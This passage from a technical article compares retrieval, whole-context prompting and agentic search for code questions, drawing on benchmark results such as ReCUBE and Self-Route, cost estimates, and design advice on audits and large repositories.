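| *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?*, average of nine sets | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.7 | 37.3 |
| The same | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.1 | 30.3 |
| Li and colleagues, 128,000 tokens | GPT-4o | 72.0 | 65.2 |
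| The same | Mistral Nemo 12B | 15.2 | 53.3 |
| Chen and colleagues, LongBench v2 | Qwen3-235B, thinking | 52 | 45 |
| The same | Qwen3-1.7B, not thinking | 29 | 34 |
| Hamilton and colleagues, safety manuals | GPT-5.4 mini | 75.9 | 67.3 |

Model strength explains much of the disagreement. Strong models do better with the whole text, but weak models often do better with a few passages. This is because a weak model's q(N) in the rule is so low that even a mediocre search gives better results.

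Averages over many models can hide this. Li and colleagues report that retrieval trailed by an average of 2.4 points at 32,000 tokens and led by 3.7 at 128,000. Without Mistral Nemo, the average difference between the two methods at 128,000 tokens is 0.2 points.

The better method also depends on the type of question. At 128,000 tokens, using the whole text scored 14.3 points higher than retrieval on questions that compare two parts of a document, because retrieval often found only one of them. Retrieval scored 22.4 points higher on questions that the document doesn't answer, where models given the whole text more often invented an answer instead of saying that there was none.

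A small change in a question's wording can change which method works better. In one test, the 2024 study hid a "passkey" in irrelevant text and asked for it. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 80.3 percent of the questions correctly with retrieval and 65.3 percent with the whole text. When the question asked for a "special token" instead, the model answered 4.6 percent correctly with retrieval and 69.3 percent with the whole text. A search for the CSV bug is sensitive to wording in the same way.

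The searches in these studies were also modest. Li and colleagues retrieved five passages of 600 tokens, about 2 percent of a 128,000-token document. On seven of the question sets in the 2024 study, retrieval scored 20.2 with one passage, 37.9 with five and 41.2 with ten, compared with 45.5 for the whole text. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) found that keeping the retrieved passages in their original order matched or beat two multistage methods, so elaborate searches may add little.

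Other conflicts come from the tests. Some older tests used texts of about 5,000 tokens, so the retrieved passages could be as long as the original. Others cut out the middle of texts that exceeded the window, which may have removed the answer. Some graded answers by word overlap, which penalised correct answers written as full sentences. Memorised answers can also distort the comparison. Alebachew and colleagues found that graph-based retrieval raised accuracy on questions about Java projects from about 58 to 64 percent, but the models had probably memorised many of the answers.

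### Whole context against an agent on code

*ReCUBE* (Hong, Ascoli and Choi, 2026) is one of the closest comparisons on code. It took recent Python projects, removed the function bodies and imports from one file at a time, and asked models to rebuild the file. In one condition, the prompt contained all the surrounding code and documentation, 71,000 tokens on average. In another, an agent based on mini-SWE-agent explored the same files. A third gave the agent extra tools that listed the callers of the missing code. The table gives the percentage of 366 files that passed all their tests.

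| Model | Context window | Whole context | Agent | Agent with caller tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small | 131,000 | 21.8 | 23.8 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 256,000 | 25.3 | 25.8 | 28.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 400,000 | 33.4 | 31.2 | 38.8 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that exploring helps less as a model's context window grows, and eventually hurts. Their evidence is weak. Results for the whole context and the plain agent differ by about eight files in either direction, the longest context (111,000 tokens) was within all three models' limits, and the models differ in more than window size. The caller tools made a clearer difference, raising GPT-5 mini's result by 7.6 points over the plain agent. Callers show how the rest of the project uses the missing code, so selecting them helped even though the whole context would have fitted.

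The "whole context" here was already a selection, because Hong and colleagues had divided the larger projects by hand into groups of related files. In a second experiment, they recombined these groups, producing contexts of up to 338,000 tokens. The input then exceeded Devstral's context window in 39 percent of the tasks. Devstral passed an average of 13.7 percent of the individual tests with the whole context and 33.7 percent as an agent. GPT-5 mini, which could read everything, passed 55.9 percent with the whole context and 54.5 percent as an agent.

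### Conditions that favour selection

When a repository exceeds the context window, a person, a search program or the model itself must select which parts to include. A repository that only just fits is also a poor candidate for a single prompt, because it leaves little room for anything else.

Whether selection helps also depends on how much of the code the task involves. A typical bug involves a few hundred lines, which a search can often find. Checking whether any function writes customer data to a log involves nearly every file, so leaving any out is risky. Models also tend to miss items when they check thousands in one prompt, so it is safer to split such a task across several prompts than to load everything at once.

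Loading the whole repository makes more sense when one session contains many questions. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, caching an 800,000-token repository is cheaper than running a 40-call search for each question once there are at least nine questions. Short searches can stay cheaper however many questions there are. The ten-call run on the CSV bug would cost about 11 cents for input, while a single cached reading of that library would cost 13 cents.

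When code changes often, an agent that searches the live files has an advantage. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* points out that such an agent needs no index and always reads the current code. Edits cause the most trouble for a whole-repository prompt, because they invalidate its cache. If a team merges a change every ten minutes, a prompt loaded in the morning will be badly out of date by noon.

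Time limits can rule out both the agent and the long prompt. In ReCUBE, GPT-5 mini took about 21 turns per file as a plain agent. If each turn takes five seconds, that is nearly two minutes, which is acceptable for a repair but too slow for completing a line while a programmer types. Completion needs a short prompt and one of the faster searches that Galimzyanov and colleagues tested, such as BM25.

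Access rights require selection even when it doesn't improve accuracy. If an employee isn't allowed to read the payroll code, a program has to remove it before the prompt reaches the model, because the model might reveal it despite an instruction to keep it secret. The same filter has to cover search results, stored summaries and anything a sub-agent reports. Employees with different rights also can't safely share one cached prompt of the whole repository, so caching saves less.

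Some users must be able to show which code an answer came from. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) notes that retrieval provides this record automatically, because the retrieved passages serve as the evidence. It also distinguishes evidence that was available from evidence the model used, and a list of retrieved files shows only what was available. A stricter method is to require exact quotations with file names and line numbers, which a program can check against the repository. This also works with a whole-repository prompt, although a correct quotation doesn't prove that the conclusion follows from it.

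### Designs that combine the two

A selection can be broad. For the CSV bug, a program could include the complete folders for exporters and shared helpers, perhaps 12,000 lines, or 132,000 tokens. The table uses invented success rates to show how this could work better than either a narrow selection or the whole repository.

| Input | R | Success rate if complete | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
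| Ten pieces, 6,600 tokens | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Two folders, 132,000 tokens | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Whole library, 660,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The best amount of code to include is the amount that maximises R × q(k). A developer can estimate it by testing selections of different sizes on a few dozen past bugs, since the files changed in each fix show roughly what the selection had to contain.

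Giving the model whole files can also work within a small token budget if the model chooses them well. The selector in *Skip the Compressor* gives the model a list of file paths and asks it twice, independently, which files must change. It keeps the files that appear in both answers, usually only one or two, then uses grep to add related definitions and callers. Asking once and cutting the answer to the same number of files worked about as well.

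Another approach is to start with retrieval and read the full text only when necessary, as in Self-Route, a method introduced in the 2024 study. The model receives the retrieved passages and either answers or writes "unanswerable", in which case it gets the full text. With GPT-4o, Self-Route matched the average score of the full text while using 61 percent of the tokens. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, it used 38 percent of the tokens and scored 3.3 points lower.

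Self-Route fails when the model treats incomplete passages as sufficient. Chen and colleagues therefore had a model choose between retrieval and the full text before any search, using the question and details such as the document's type, length and opening lines. On the LaRA questions, graded from 0 to 4, Qwen3-235B in thinking mode averaged 3.33 with retrieval and 3.51 with the full text. Self-Route scored 3.34, although it used the full text for 34 percent of the questions. Choosing in advance scored 3.43 and used the full text for 27 percent. In code repair, a failing test is a better signal than either method provides, because it shows that the first attempt did not work.

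A program can also read everything in separate calls. Li and colleagues split texts that were too long for the window into parts, asked the same question about each part, and took a vote among the answers. This kept each input short without leaving out any text. On one multiple-choice set, it raised the score of Qwen2.5 7B from 67.7 to 87.9 percent, above the 76.0 percent that GPT-4o scored on shortened texts.

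Compression could let a model see the whole repository in outline and a few files in full. *On the Effectiveness of Context Compression for Repository-Level Tasks* (2026) found that models generating or completing code could do better with code compressed into vectors than with the full text. For repairs, however, the files to edit should stay uncompressed.

### Four decisions

When the question is about a small library of 5,000 lines, the whole library should go into the prompt. It takes about 55,000 tokens, which cost 44 cents to read the first time on Claude Fable 5.2 without caching, and about a cent for each later question once cached. Without a search step, no relevant code is left out, and leading models handle most questions well at this length. A programmer who only wants to find where a named function is defined should use grep, which doesn't need a model.

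An agent is the better choice for fixing a bug in a mid-sized service of 60,000 lines, even though the code fits into the window. Neither approach is clearly more accurate in the single-shot tests, but an agent can reproduce the fault, check its repair and find the callers that the repair might break, and it usually costs much less. If the code still fails its tests after several attempts, the agent has probably settled on the wrong part of the code. It is then worth spending a few dollars to load the relevant folders, or the whole service, into a fresh prompt and ask where else the fault could be.

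A change across a very large shared repository needs selection at every stage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a benchmark of 370 tasks on projects as large as Chromium, which has about 35 million lines. At 11 tokens a line, that is 385 million tokens, hundreds of times the largest general context window. If the task is to replace a function with 500 callers, a search that finds each caller with 99 percent probability would find all of them less than 1 percent of the time, assuming the misses are independent. The list of callers should therefore come from a compiler or a complete symbol index, plus a text search for names the program builds at run time. An agent can then change the callers in small groups and run the affected tests after each group. In work on the benchmark, two ways of measuring the same retrieval tool gave different results, so a company choosing such a tool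 should measure finished changes as well as search results.

An audit that must read every file should use a script that sends the files one at a time, with the audit rules and the signatures of the functions each file calls, and records a result for each. A relevance search might skip the file with the flaw, and a single prompt containing every file gives no assurance that the model checked each one. If the 60,000-line library has 300 files and each call repeats 3,000 tokens of cached instructions and signatures, the input costs about $5.50 on Fable 5.2, only slightly more than reading the library in one prompt. If one reading catches 80 percent of flaws, a second would raise that to 96 percent, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first's. Some flaws appear only when the model reads two files together, such as a function that relies on its callers to check a password. To catch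 these, the script needs another pass that follows the call graph and puts each sensitive function in the same prompt as its callers.
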